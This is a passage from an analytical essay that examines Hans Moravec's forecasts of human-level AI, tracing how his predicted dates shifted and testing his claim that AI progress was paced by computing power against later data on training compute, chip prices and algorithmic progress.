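| 100 million MIPS for $1,000 before 2030 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | RTX 5080, 2025, $999 | Just over half |
| 100 million MIPS for $1,000 before 2030 | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | RTX 5080, 2025, $999 | Met, for the card alone |
| 100 million megabytes for $1,000 before 2030 | Working memory | $1 million at $10 per gigabyte | Short by a factor of 1,000 |

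Which row matters most depends on the software. If human-level programs had turned out to be long chains of varied instructions, the processor figures would be the right test, and Moravec's forecast would have failed badly. The most capable AI programs are neural networks, which mostly multiply and add, so the low-precision figures for graphics chips are a fairer test.

These programs also need far less memory than Moravec allowed. DeepSeek's R1 stores most of its 671 billion weights in one byte each, for a total of roughly 700 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of his figure for the brain. At $10 per gigabyte, that memory costs about $7,000. The RTX 5080 is fast enough to meet his target for the brain, but its 16 gigabytes of memory can hold only about a fortieth of R1.

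## Choosing an affordable price and reading off a date

Reading a date off a curve of falling computer prices requires first deciding how much a human-level machine may cost. Moravec varied this number more than any other in his procedure, from $10 million, the price of a supercomputer, to about $5, the price of a pocket calculator. That is a factor of two million, or 21 doublings, which take 21 years at one doubling a year and 42 years at one every two years.

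### The forecasts in order

The table lists Moravec's forecasts as he originally made them. "Hardware" means human-equivalent hardware. Where he gave a number of years rather than a date, the date in the table is that many years after the year of writing.

| Written | What arrives | Price | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 memo | Hardware | $1 million | 1986 | 10 |
| 1978, *Today's Computers* | Machines that think as well as people | About $1 million | 1988 | 10 |
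| 1978, same essay | The same | A pocket calculator's | 2003 | 25 |
| 1978, *The Endless Frontier* | Hardware, general-purpose | $10 million | By 2000 | 22 |
| 1978, same essay | Hardware, partly special-purpose | A year's salary | By 1998 | 20 |
| 1978, same essay | "Truly smart machines" | None given | By 2010 | 32 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | Hardware | $10 million | Before 2010 | 22 |
| 1988, same book | Human equivalence in machines | None given | About 2028 | 40 |
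| 1988, same book | Hardware | $1,000 | By 2030 | 42 |
| 1998 paper | Hardware | $1,000 | 2020s | Up to 32 |
| 1998, preface to *Robot* | Humanlike competence | $1,000 | About 2038 | 40 |
| 1999, *Robot* | Human-level machines | None given | By 2040 | 41 |

Moravec kept the ten-year forecast for a while as he revised the essay. *Today's Computers* is a 1978 revision of an essay dated July 1976, and an intermediate version, *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), also says that the gap could close in ten years. He seems not to have recalculated the number, since the price chart in the 1978 version still ends in 1976. Counting from 1976 would make its first two dates 1986 and 2001.

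The pocket-calculator forecast was the boldest. A simple calculator cost $5 in 1976, so a million-dollar machine would have to become 200,000 times cheaper in 15 years. At Moravec's usual rate of a tenfold drop every five years, that would take more than 26 years. He expected a faster drop partly because "increasingly cheaper and better robot labor" would keep pushing down the cost of electronics.

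In *The Endless Frontier*, dated the same year, Moravec was much more cautious. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers on the market. At $10 million each, they would cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". He also left out the sudden price collapse that he had expected microprocessors to cause. At the usual rate, computing becomes 10,000 times cheaper in 20 years, which would bring the price down to $10 million around 2000. Wiring circuits for particular jobs could make them up to a thousand times more powerful, cutting the price to as little as $10,000, about what an American worker earned in a year in 1978.

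Moravec based the 2010 date in that essay on a comparison with evolution, not on prices. He noted that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he thought they would have "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980. Another 30-year step gives 2010. This method is weak because different milestones would give a different date.

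Between 1976 and 1999, Moravec changed his predicted date for human-level machines from about 1986 to 2040, a delay of 54 years. The time he expected it to take grew from about 10 years to 41.

Between the 1976 memo and *Mind Children*, Moravec's date for affordable hardware moved by 44 years, from 1986 to 2030. At the book's rate of one doubling every two years, lowering the price he counted as affordable from $1 million to $1,000 accounts for 20 of those years. Raising his estimate of the brain's computing power from 1 trillion to 10 trillion operations per second accounts for almost seven. The date moved by the remaining 17 or so years because computer prices did not collapse as he had expected.

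After 1988, Moravec stopped pushing back the date for affordable hardware. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold again in 1998, but prices had been falling faster, and he still expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain before 2030. His date for human-level machines moved later because *Robot* places their arrival at the end of four generations of robots, each lasting a decade.

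### Moravec's own account

In his 2004 history of these predictions, Moravec remembers the first one differently. He recalls planning to connect a million microprocessors in an "Apollo scale effort" that would take about ten years and cost a few billion dollars. He adds that by the end of the 1970s it was clear no such project would happen.

Six years earlier, Moravec (1998) gave a similar account in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. He wrote that the 1978 essay, which the science fiction magazine *Analog* had bought, "implausibly" called for someone to spend billions on hardware for a single humanlike machine.

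But the essay gives a price of a million dollars, as the 1976 memo does, and relies on the consumer market to bring the price down that far. The two figures are probably connected. Buying the million $1,000 computers in Moravec's example all at once would have cost a billion dollars, and the price would have fallen to a million dollars after a ten-year wait.

The forecast Moravec published did not depend on a crash program, so it got a fair test even though nobody started one. It failed because computer prices fell much too slowly.

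The 2004 account is more reliable on what came next. In it, Moravec recalls that he then hoped for a supercomputer in about 20 years, which fits *The Endless Frontier*. He also gives the price of the personal computer in *Mind Children* as $10,000. The book's figure is $1,000, but the higher one already appears in the 1998 preface.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about advanced AI, opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an imaginary Moravec who predicts strong AI in about 2010. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* summarizes that essay and gives the same date as a prediction Moravec made in 1988.

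Several readers objected in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that Moravec had predicted only cheap hardware in the 2020s, without committing to how long it would take to build intelligent systems with it. gwern's description fits the 1998 paper, but Yudkowsky reasonably answered that Moravec might have changed his forecast in the ten years after the book. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky had misread a sentence about hardware, in which Moravec says that if progress continues at the same rate, the power "required for a humanlike computer" will cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

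The sentence gives 2010 for a computer, and an expensive one. The dates for intelligent machines elsewhere in the book are all later:

- The book opens with Moravec's belief that robots with human intelligence will be "common within fifty years", a line that Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes. That means by 2038.
- A heading on page 68 promises "Human equivalence in 40 years", or 2028. Commenters disagreed about whether this meant intelligent machines or only the hardware, but the publisher's description of Moravec's book applies the forty years to machines.
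- On page 70, Moravec describes the robot that will work alongside people in "half a century". It reasons far better than a person, while its senses and movements are about as good as ours.

Moravec's own summary supports the same conclusion. In the 1998 preface, he writes that *Mind Children* had rescheduled "humanlike performance" for personal computers in forty years. He wrote this 23 years before Yudkowsky's essay, so he can't have been defending himself against it.

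In *Mind Children*, Moravec therefore predicted human-level machines around 2028 and expected them to be common by 2038. As of late 2026, the 2028 date is still more than a year away. He had given an earlier date for smart machines, 2010, which is now 16 years overdue. That forecast appeared a decade before *Mind Children*, in *The Endless Frontier*, and he based it on the comparison with evolution.

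A better argument for 2010 is that Moravec should have predicted it, whether or not he did. If lack of computing power is what holds AI back, human-level AI ought to appear soon after the first computer that is powerful enough, and by his figures that was the supercomputer of 2010. To predict 2028 or 2030 instead, he needed a reason why nobody would use that supercomputer for AI.

### Why he waited for a $1,000 computer

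Moravec (1998) says in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the best supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars, could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of 100 of his figure for the brain. But he saw no point in using a $20 million machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of real people were available for much less. Physicists needed such machines for simulations that nothing cheaper could run, so AI would have to wait for prices to fall.

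A $1,000 computer costs 1/20,000 as much as a $20 million one, a difference of about 14 doublings. If both kinds of machine give the same speed per dollar, the $1,000 computer reaches a given speed about 14 years after the $20 million one with yearly doubling, and about 21 years after it with a doubling every 18 months.

Even on its own terms, the argument supports a price far above $1,000, which is closer to what a household might spend on an appliance. An employer would pay much more for a machine that did one person's job. The average American wage in 1998 was about $29,000, so a machine at that price would pay for itself in roughly a year, ignoring electricity and repairs. This is the "year's salary" that Moravec had used in 1978. It is 29 times $1,000, so using it would bring the date forward by about five doublings.

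Moravec also had a reason to care about what ordinary researchers could afford. In March 1998 he made a simple model for Hanson. It assumes that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation costing $100,000 a year, including support, and that the cost of computing halves every year. In year 20 the workstations reach 100 million MIPS, and human-level AI arrives. If the funders instead fire all but ten of the researchers and give each of the ten a $10-million-a-year supercomputer, the machines are powerful enough in year 14.

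He doubted this would work, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. Even if they succeeded, few jobs would be worth $10 million a year, so most people would still wait several years to benefit.

### Villa's objection

A reader named David Villa challenged the economic argument in April 1998, in the same set of commentaries. He thought $20 million was a reasonable price for showing that human-level AI was possible, which serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted. Governments spent far more on testing theories of particle physics. Villa added that if $20 million nearly bought a human-level machine, $30 or $40 million might buy a better one. That machine could help design its successors, eventually leading to minds that were both powerful and cheap. In that case, comparing the first machine with one worker's salary would greatly undervalue it.

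Moravec didn't dispute that such a machine would be valuable, but replied that nobody with money believed in it. He wrote that physicists who split atoms had also seemed like oddballs until the atomic bomb, and that no one outside a small circle expected anything comparable from AI. The project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because whoever bought the computer would have to keep paying to use it. Governments had invested on that scale in automatic translation and in systems for managing nuclear war in the 1960s, but the computers of the time were much too weak.

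He also thought it was better to wait than to spend more, because computer power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending. He was therefore content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

The 2020 date is hard to reconcile with the preface to *Robot*, which Moravec dated the following month and which gives a forecast of forty years. The 2020 date is close to the result of his model for Hanson, where AI arrives as soon as ordinary computers are fast enough. The later date in the preface allows for the generations of robots in between.

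The argument for waiting until computers get cheaper depends on how fast prices fall. If speed per dollar doubles every year, a project that spends 100 times as much gets the same computing power less than seven years sooner. But the graphics chips that AI researchers commonly used between 2006 and 2021 took about two years to double in speed per dollar. At that rate, spending 100 times as much saves about 13 years, and going from $1,000 to $20 million saves about 29. Moravec expected prices to fall faster than they did, so he underestimated how much time extra spending could save.

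### One model, many users

For over a decade, Moravec was right that the most powerful computers would be used for work other than AI. The fastest supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, and its owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons. In 2012, three researchers set off the current boom in AI by winning an image-recognition contest with a neural network they trained on two gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each.

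Then companies began to spend on a scale that neither Moravec nor Villa had considered. At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion of combined capital spending that year. Not all of it was for AI, but much of it was for data centers and their chips. That $500 billion would buy 25,000 of Moravec's $20 million supercomputers. The entire Apollo program cost roughly $300 billion in today's money. Moravec had told Villa that if household robots took off, market forces would bring in investment "dwarfing any government program". He was right about the size of the investment, although language models attracted most of it.

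One model serves millions of people, so these companies don't compare the price of a computer with the wage of one worker. Developing the model costs the same whether it has one user or a million, and a company can copy the finished model onto as many computers as it likes. Villa's $20 million comes to $20 per person for a million users.

The computers that run the model can also serve many people at once. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for hundreds of conversations, each conversation becomes much cheaper.

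DeepSeek explained in early 2025 how it did this with R1. To write answers, it spread the model over groups of 144 chips, a variant of Nvidia's H100. Every eight chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22, so a whole group could serve more than 12,000 people at once. At $26,000 per chip, the group cost about $3.7 million, which hardly any individual could afford, but this came to only around $300 for each person it was serving. That figure is below Moravec's $1,000, though it leaves out the rest of the servers and the chips that read the users' questions.

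Moravec used most of this reasoning himself in the chapter where he dismisses the $20 million ersatz human. He points out there that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they learn from one another. He expected manufacturers to train them on factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into huge numbers of machines. A manufacturer could afford such a computer because every robot it sold would help to pay for it. Copies of the first human-level program could share its cost in the same way, but Moravec compared the whole cost with the value of one person's work.

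Without the economic argument, Moravec's method would have given a date of about 2005, when the first supercomputer reached his figure for the brain. No human-level machine followed, so the price of hardware can't have been the only obstacle. Nobody then knew how to write or train the software, and training takes far more computing than running the finished program.

The argument still has some force for robots, which Moravec mainly had in mind. Thousands of people can share a language model, but a robot washing dishes in one kitchen can't work in another at the same time. Each household needs its own robot, whose arms, motors and sensors must be affordable even if the program that controls them costs almost nothing to copy.

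## Testing the claim that AI stalled for lack of computing power

Moravec's method assumes that AI improves about as fast as the computers its researchers use. In 1998 the field's history seemed to contradict this, because computers had improved enormously for half a century while AI programs had barely reached the level of an insect on his own scale. Many long-time researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been using the better computers. He wrote that computing in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

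The first number fits Moravec's doubling times. Doubling every two years until 1980 and every 18 months after that gives 16.7 doublings in 30 years, or a factor of about 100,000. The second number depends on what AI laboratories bought.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day. Early programs for reasoning and translation disappointed their sponsors, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept up moderate support in case AI suddenly succeeded. Support fell again around 1970. As computers got cheaper, laboratories spent less on each one, so their machines got no faster. The costs and speeds below come from the 1998 paper, except the cost of the PDP-10, which Moravec gave in 2004.

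| Period | Typical AI computer | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
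| 1994 | Individual researcher's computer | Not given | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Individual researcher's computer | Not given | 500 MIPS |

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) contrasts AI research with nuclear weapons research. Both fields used supercomputers in the early 1960s. The weapons laboratories then upgraded repeatedly, while AI researchers worked on old hardware through the 1970s. After 1990, AI researchers stopped moving to cheaper machines, and their computers got faster instead. Speed rose from 1 MIPS to 500, or nine doublings, in eight years.

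The stall was less complete than the table suggests. The IBM 704 executed about 40,000 instructions per second and the PDP-1 performed about 100,000 additions per second, so speed rose 10- to 25-fold before leveling off at 1 MIPS. Researchers also had to share the early machines. In the 1976 memo, Moravec estimated that sharing left each user with about a tenth of a PDP-10. Someone who moved to a Sun-3 in the 1980s had the whole machine, and so about ten times as much computing power, even though both computers ran at 1 MIPS. These gains are still very small compared with a factor of 100,000.

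In the memo's last section, titled "Bombast", Moravec tried to explain why so few of his colleagues complained about the shortage of computing power. He thought they had stopped discussing it partly from wishful thinking and partly from fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. He also accused the field of snobbery. In his view, its leaders wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with intelligent machines derived from a few laws of intelligence, and they disdained the idea that the problem was mainly engineering. He wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first searched for universal laws of rocket construction.

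### Progress after 1990, and chess before it

If slow computers held AI back, AI should have improved wherever researchers got faster ones. Moravec's 1998 paper gives several examples. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, as common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 MIPS. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II transcribed continuous speech from any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have needed almost five years at 1 MIPS.

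EQP is the clearest of these cases, because the same program would have been practically useless on a slower machine. Sphinx II also needed hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers, so its success was not due to speed alone.

Chess offers a comparison from the decades when AI stalled, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, including supercomputers they were testing before delivery to the weapons laboratories. The programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Moravec credited this mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions.

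Progress in computer chess supports Moravec's claim that AI stalled for lack of computing power, but chess programmers already had a method that played better the further ahead it searched. Even in chess, playing strength did not depend on speed alone, since Pocket Fritz 4 later reached grandmaster level on a phone.

### McCarthy's arithmetic

Moravec claimed in his memo that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. This was the weakest point in his argument. John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough, called the claim "simply false" in his May 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*.

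He then turned Moravec's own numbers against him. Moravec had pictured human vision as about 1,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image, each of which would take a PDP-10 about 160 seconds. One picture would therefore take

1,000 × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, he expected interpreting a picture to take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. So if computer vision lacked only speed, Moravec could give the computer one photograph and get a human-quality interpretation the next day. Moravec had also assumed that a program could skip most of the operations, which would cut the time on the PDP-10 to less than three hours.

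Nobody could give such a demonstration, because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply. McCarthy was right about this. The vision programs of 1976 gave poor answers, and running them on a faster computer would only have produced the same answers sooner.

However, this does not answer Moravec's better argument, that slow machines limit how many experiments a researcher can run. A programmer may be unable to develop a method on a machine that is fast enough to run it once. Suppose the programmer has to test each change on 50 pictures. At 44 hours per picture, one test takes three months of uninterrupted PDP-10 time, compared with eight seconds on a machine a million times faster.

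AlexNet, the neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, took far more computation to train than it takes to run. Naming the main object in a picture takes about 1.4 billion arithmetic steps. Counting each step as one instruction, a 1-MIPS computer could do that in 24 minutes, far less than McCarthy's 44 hours, although it would have to keep fetching the network's 60 million weights from disks. Training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ steps, which would take 15,000 years at 1 MIPS and 30 years at the 500 MIPS of 1998. AlexNet's designers trained it in less than a week in 2012, using two graphics cards.

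McCarthy was therefore right that a computer of the 1970s could run a much better vision program than anyone had written, but it could not have trained this network. The basic training method, backpropagation, had been well known since 1986, and researchers were using similar networks to read handwritten digits by 1989. They then had to wait for faster hardware and for a collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

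### Which researcher's computer matters?

In March 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that this machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS.

Moravec answered that the few million dollars spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. Some groups had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. His own trial of the Connection Machine had been little more successful.

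The typical AI program may have been limited to 1 MIPS until 1990, but the best-equipped programs had more computing power. In the late 1980s, for example, Dean Pomerleau used the Warp computer at Moravec's own university, Carnegie Mellon, to train ALVINN, a neural network that steered a Navlab vehicle. Warp could perform up to 100 million arithmetic steps per second.

The model that Moravec made for Hanson, in which funders fire researchers to buy faster computers for the rest, also covers less drastic cuts.

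| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 baseline workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times the baseline | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times the baseline | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times the baseline | 14 |

The model holds total spending on computers constant and leaves out the salaries saved by the firings. Spending that money on computers too would bring the last date forward by about another year.

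Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, an equation giving the rate of successful experiments for any combination of researchers and computer power. He added that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

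Moravec did not give an equation relating computing power to the rate of AI progress, so his claim is vague. If computing power is the "pacing factor", doubling it might double the rate of progress or raise it by a tenth. He also relied on two different quantities. His account of the stall depends on the speed of each machine, while his argument about trial and error depends on the number of experiments, and thousands of slow workstations can run many experiments in parallel.

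Companies later tried something close to Hanson's proposal. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that from late 2015 a few large corporations trained models with 10 to 100 times the usual amount of computation. One of the earliest of these models was AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016.

### Knowledge and structure

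Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec relied on chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought they needed faster computers, and had instead chosen problems where the difficulty was how much a program knew. Evidence that speed mattered in chess would not show that it mattered for common sense.

Moravec replied that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone gather the terabytes. Moravec conceded that larger systems would need far more data than anyone had yet gathered, and hoped a commercial robot industry would provide it.

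People writing on the internet provided much of the knowledge that AI programs needed. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens, which is more than a terabyte of text. Training turned that text into something a program could use, so more computing could help solve what had seemed to be a problem of knowledge. But this also required the text to exist in digital form and a method of learning from it without people labeling every fact, and a supercomputer would not have given the AI researchers of 1975 either one.

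Włodzisław Duch had objected that speed was not enough without the right structure. He thought this structure was fairly simple in chess, where a program searches a tree of moves, but more complex in Go and still more complex in everyday thinking. Brain simulation had a similar problem, since researchers could model a few neurons well or many neurons crudely.

Go was a good test of this claim. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its early matches than Deep Blue had, because it used neural networks to pick promising moves and judge positions. Duch was right that Go needed a different design, but Moravec was also right about the need for computing power, since training those networks took an enormous amount of computation.

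A comparison by Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues report, is harder to reconcile with the idea that computing power is enough. GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much training computation as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. Yet AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, while GPT-3 can write essays, translate and answer questions. Their designers gave them very different data and structures.

### Records of training compute

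Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 important learning systems, counting only each system's final training run. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with a 95% range of 17 to 29 months. At that rate it grows about 120,000-fold in 30 years, almost exactly Moravec's figure for computing in general. An earlier OpenAI analysis, with ten systems from before 2012, gave a doubling time of about two years. Neither trend suggests a 30-year freeze in the computing power used for AI.

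Moravec could still be right about the speed of the machines, because training compute also depends on how long they run. A program that trains for ten seconds at 1 MIPS uses 10 million instructions. The same computer would use 120,000 times as many if it ran for two weeks. Researchers did become willing to wait that long. Moravec told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays.

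The estimates also include only 19 systems from before 2010, too few to show clearly what happened in any one decade. All 19 learn from data, whereas the leading AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s mostly followed rules that people had written. The estimates therefore leave out programs that Moravec's claim covers.

The timing of the recovery is a bigger problem for Moravec's claim. He dated the turning point to 1990, but Sevilla and colleagues place it around 2010, when the doubling time of the computing used to train most systems fell to about six months. Faster desktop computers in the 1990s helped the applications he listed, but a much larger increase in computing came twenty years later.

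### Cheaper chips or larger budgets

Falling prices account for only a minor part of the increase in training compute since 2010. At one doubling every 5.7 months, training compute doubles 21 times in ten years, growing about two-million-fold. Over roughly the same period, the speed per dollar of the graphics chips that AI researchers commonly used doubled every 2.07 years, or fewer than five times in a decade. The other 16 doublings came mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

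AlexNet and GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, illustrate this. OpenAI has not published the details, but outside estimates are that GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips roughly three months to train. At about $10,000 each, the chips cost $250 million, compared with $1,000 for AlexNet's two gaming cards. The increase in training compute breaks down roughly as

250,000 (more money for chips) × 17 (longer training) × 10 (more speed per dollar) ≈ 43 million.

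The last factor would be somewhat larger if both teams had used the same class of chip, since gaming cards are cheap for their speed. Even so, a researcher with $1,000 still to spend would have gained a factor of ten or a few tens, not tens of millions. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) asks what Moravec's forecasts underweighted most, and suggests speed, memory, data, algorithms, energy and willingness to spend as candidates. For training, the answer is clearly willingness to spend, because Moravec projected the price of computing and assumed that AI budgets would stay modest.

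Data have no separate share in this calculation. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic steps for each weight and each token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Doubling the amount of training text doubles the computation needed to train a model of a given size. A developer who has the chips but no new text can enlarge the model or repeat the old text, but both usually help less than increasing the model's size and its data together.

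### Better algorithms and the scale they need

Researchers have also found ways to get more from the same computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is faster than chips improved. Epoch AI still attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to increased computation, because training compute had grown faster than this efficiency.

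Such estimates usually treat algorithms and computing power as separate contributions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, uses an equation of this form:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

The study assumes that better algorithms increase b, which helps every model equally, whatever its training compute. But they might instead increase k, which would help models with more training compute more. The researchers leave testing this to future work because it requires comparable models trained with very different amounts of compute.

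In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption and found that it fails. They attributed 88% of the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training compute grows. One was replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The 88% figure applies to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

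This is good evidence for Moravec's side of the argument. Researchers with 1-MIPS computers would have gained little from the transformer. Most of the benefit usually credited to the algorithm appeared only because computing power also grew.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with an extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In the extreme model, this holds only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T². If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but better algorithms then add nothing until training compute increases.

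The paper also cautions that cause and effect may be reversed. Developers knew their budgets were growing, so they looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If computing had stayed scarce, they might have found more that worked well at small scale. Moravec himself made his three-dimensional mapping program a hundred times faster after the Connection Machine failed to help him.

### Necessary but not sufficient

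Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, gave the best-known modern version of the argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that methods based on search and learning, which improve with more computing, had repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. Moravec attributed the stall to a lack of computing power, but on Sutton's account many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s would have performed badly on any computer, because a fixed set of hand-written rules gives the same answers at any speed.

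Moravec did not foresee which methods would benefit from more computing power. He told Sandberg in 1998 that more specialized ways to organize control and learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave at 77, reports that he considers AI broadly on schedule but admits he was wrong to expect that advanced AI would consist of modules programmers wrote for particular functions, rather than networks that develop their abilities from data.

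Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, an essay dated 30 December, presented the 1976 memo as the origin of what he called the "Compute Theory of Everything". He had spent months at Oxford designing specialized networks for computer vision, until a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. A blog post the following week, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), quoted him at length but objected that computing power, though necessary, was not sufficient, and that language models were too limited for more computing power to solve every problem.

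The evidence supports the blog post's general point, whatever limits language models turn out to have. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than early machines had, and training AlexNet on a PDP-10 would have taken 15,000 years. But computing power was not enough by itself, since the first supercomputer to reach Moravec's figure for the brain, in 2005, produced no comparable advance in AI. Calling computing power the "pacing factor" fits the years since 2012 fairly well, because researchers had methods that kept improving with scale. It fits 1960 to 1990 less well, because researchers had no such methods for most problems.

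Gwern's collection includes an AI-drafted question about whether McCarthy was simply wrong or "right about theory but wrong about scale". The second description is fairer. The field did need new ideas, but it found several of the important ones by running experiments far too large for the computers McCarthy thought sufficient.

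## Predicting which human skills machines reach first

Moravec expected computers to overtake people at one skill after another, in a roughly predictable order. In the 1998 paper, he describes human abilities as a landscape in which higher ground means greater human skill. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the mountain peaks. He compares growing computer power to a flood slowly rising over the whole landscape.

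Computers began replacing human calculators and record clerks around 1950. By 1998 they had advanced to harder skills such as chess, where Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, and theorem proving, where EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture. Moravec expected them to master even the human skills that are hardest for machines by 2048.

### Why seeing is harder than chess

The order in which Moravec expected machines to reach human skills comes from what people now call Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers had learned this in the early 1970s, when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls that the reasoning programs of the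 time did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon could play chess like grandmasters if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection organized large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. People overlook how well they see because everyone else sees just as well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not very good at it. It is therefore easier for a program to match people at chess than at vision.

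In 1991 Moravec made a rough estimate that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He illustrated the gap in arithmetic with calculations of pi. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

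In *Mind Children*, Moravec had used a growth rate of a thousandfold every 20 years, at which a millionfold increase takes 40 years. At that rate, average computers would have matched people at arithmetic in about 1951, 40 years before 1991, and would match them at perception in about 2031. The flood metaphor thus applies the same forecasting method to one skill at a time, with a separate computing requirement and date for each.

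Many people now use "Moravec's paradox" loosely to mean that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. The short essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* points out that Moravec's original claim was probably about how much computation each skill needs. A forecast based on computer prices depends on that original claim rather than the looser one.

### The order so far

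Computers overtook people at board games roughly as Moravec expected. By his account, the program Chinook had consistently beaten the human checkers champion since 1994. Programs then beat top human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016.

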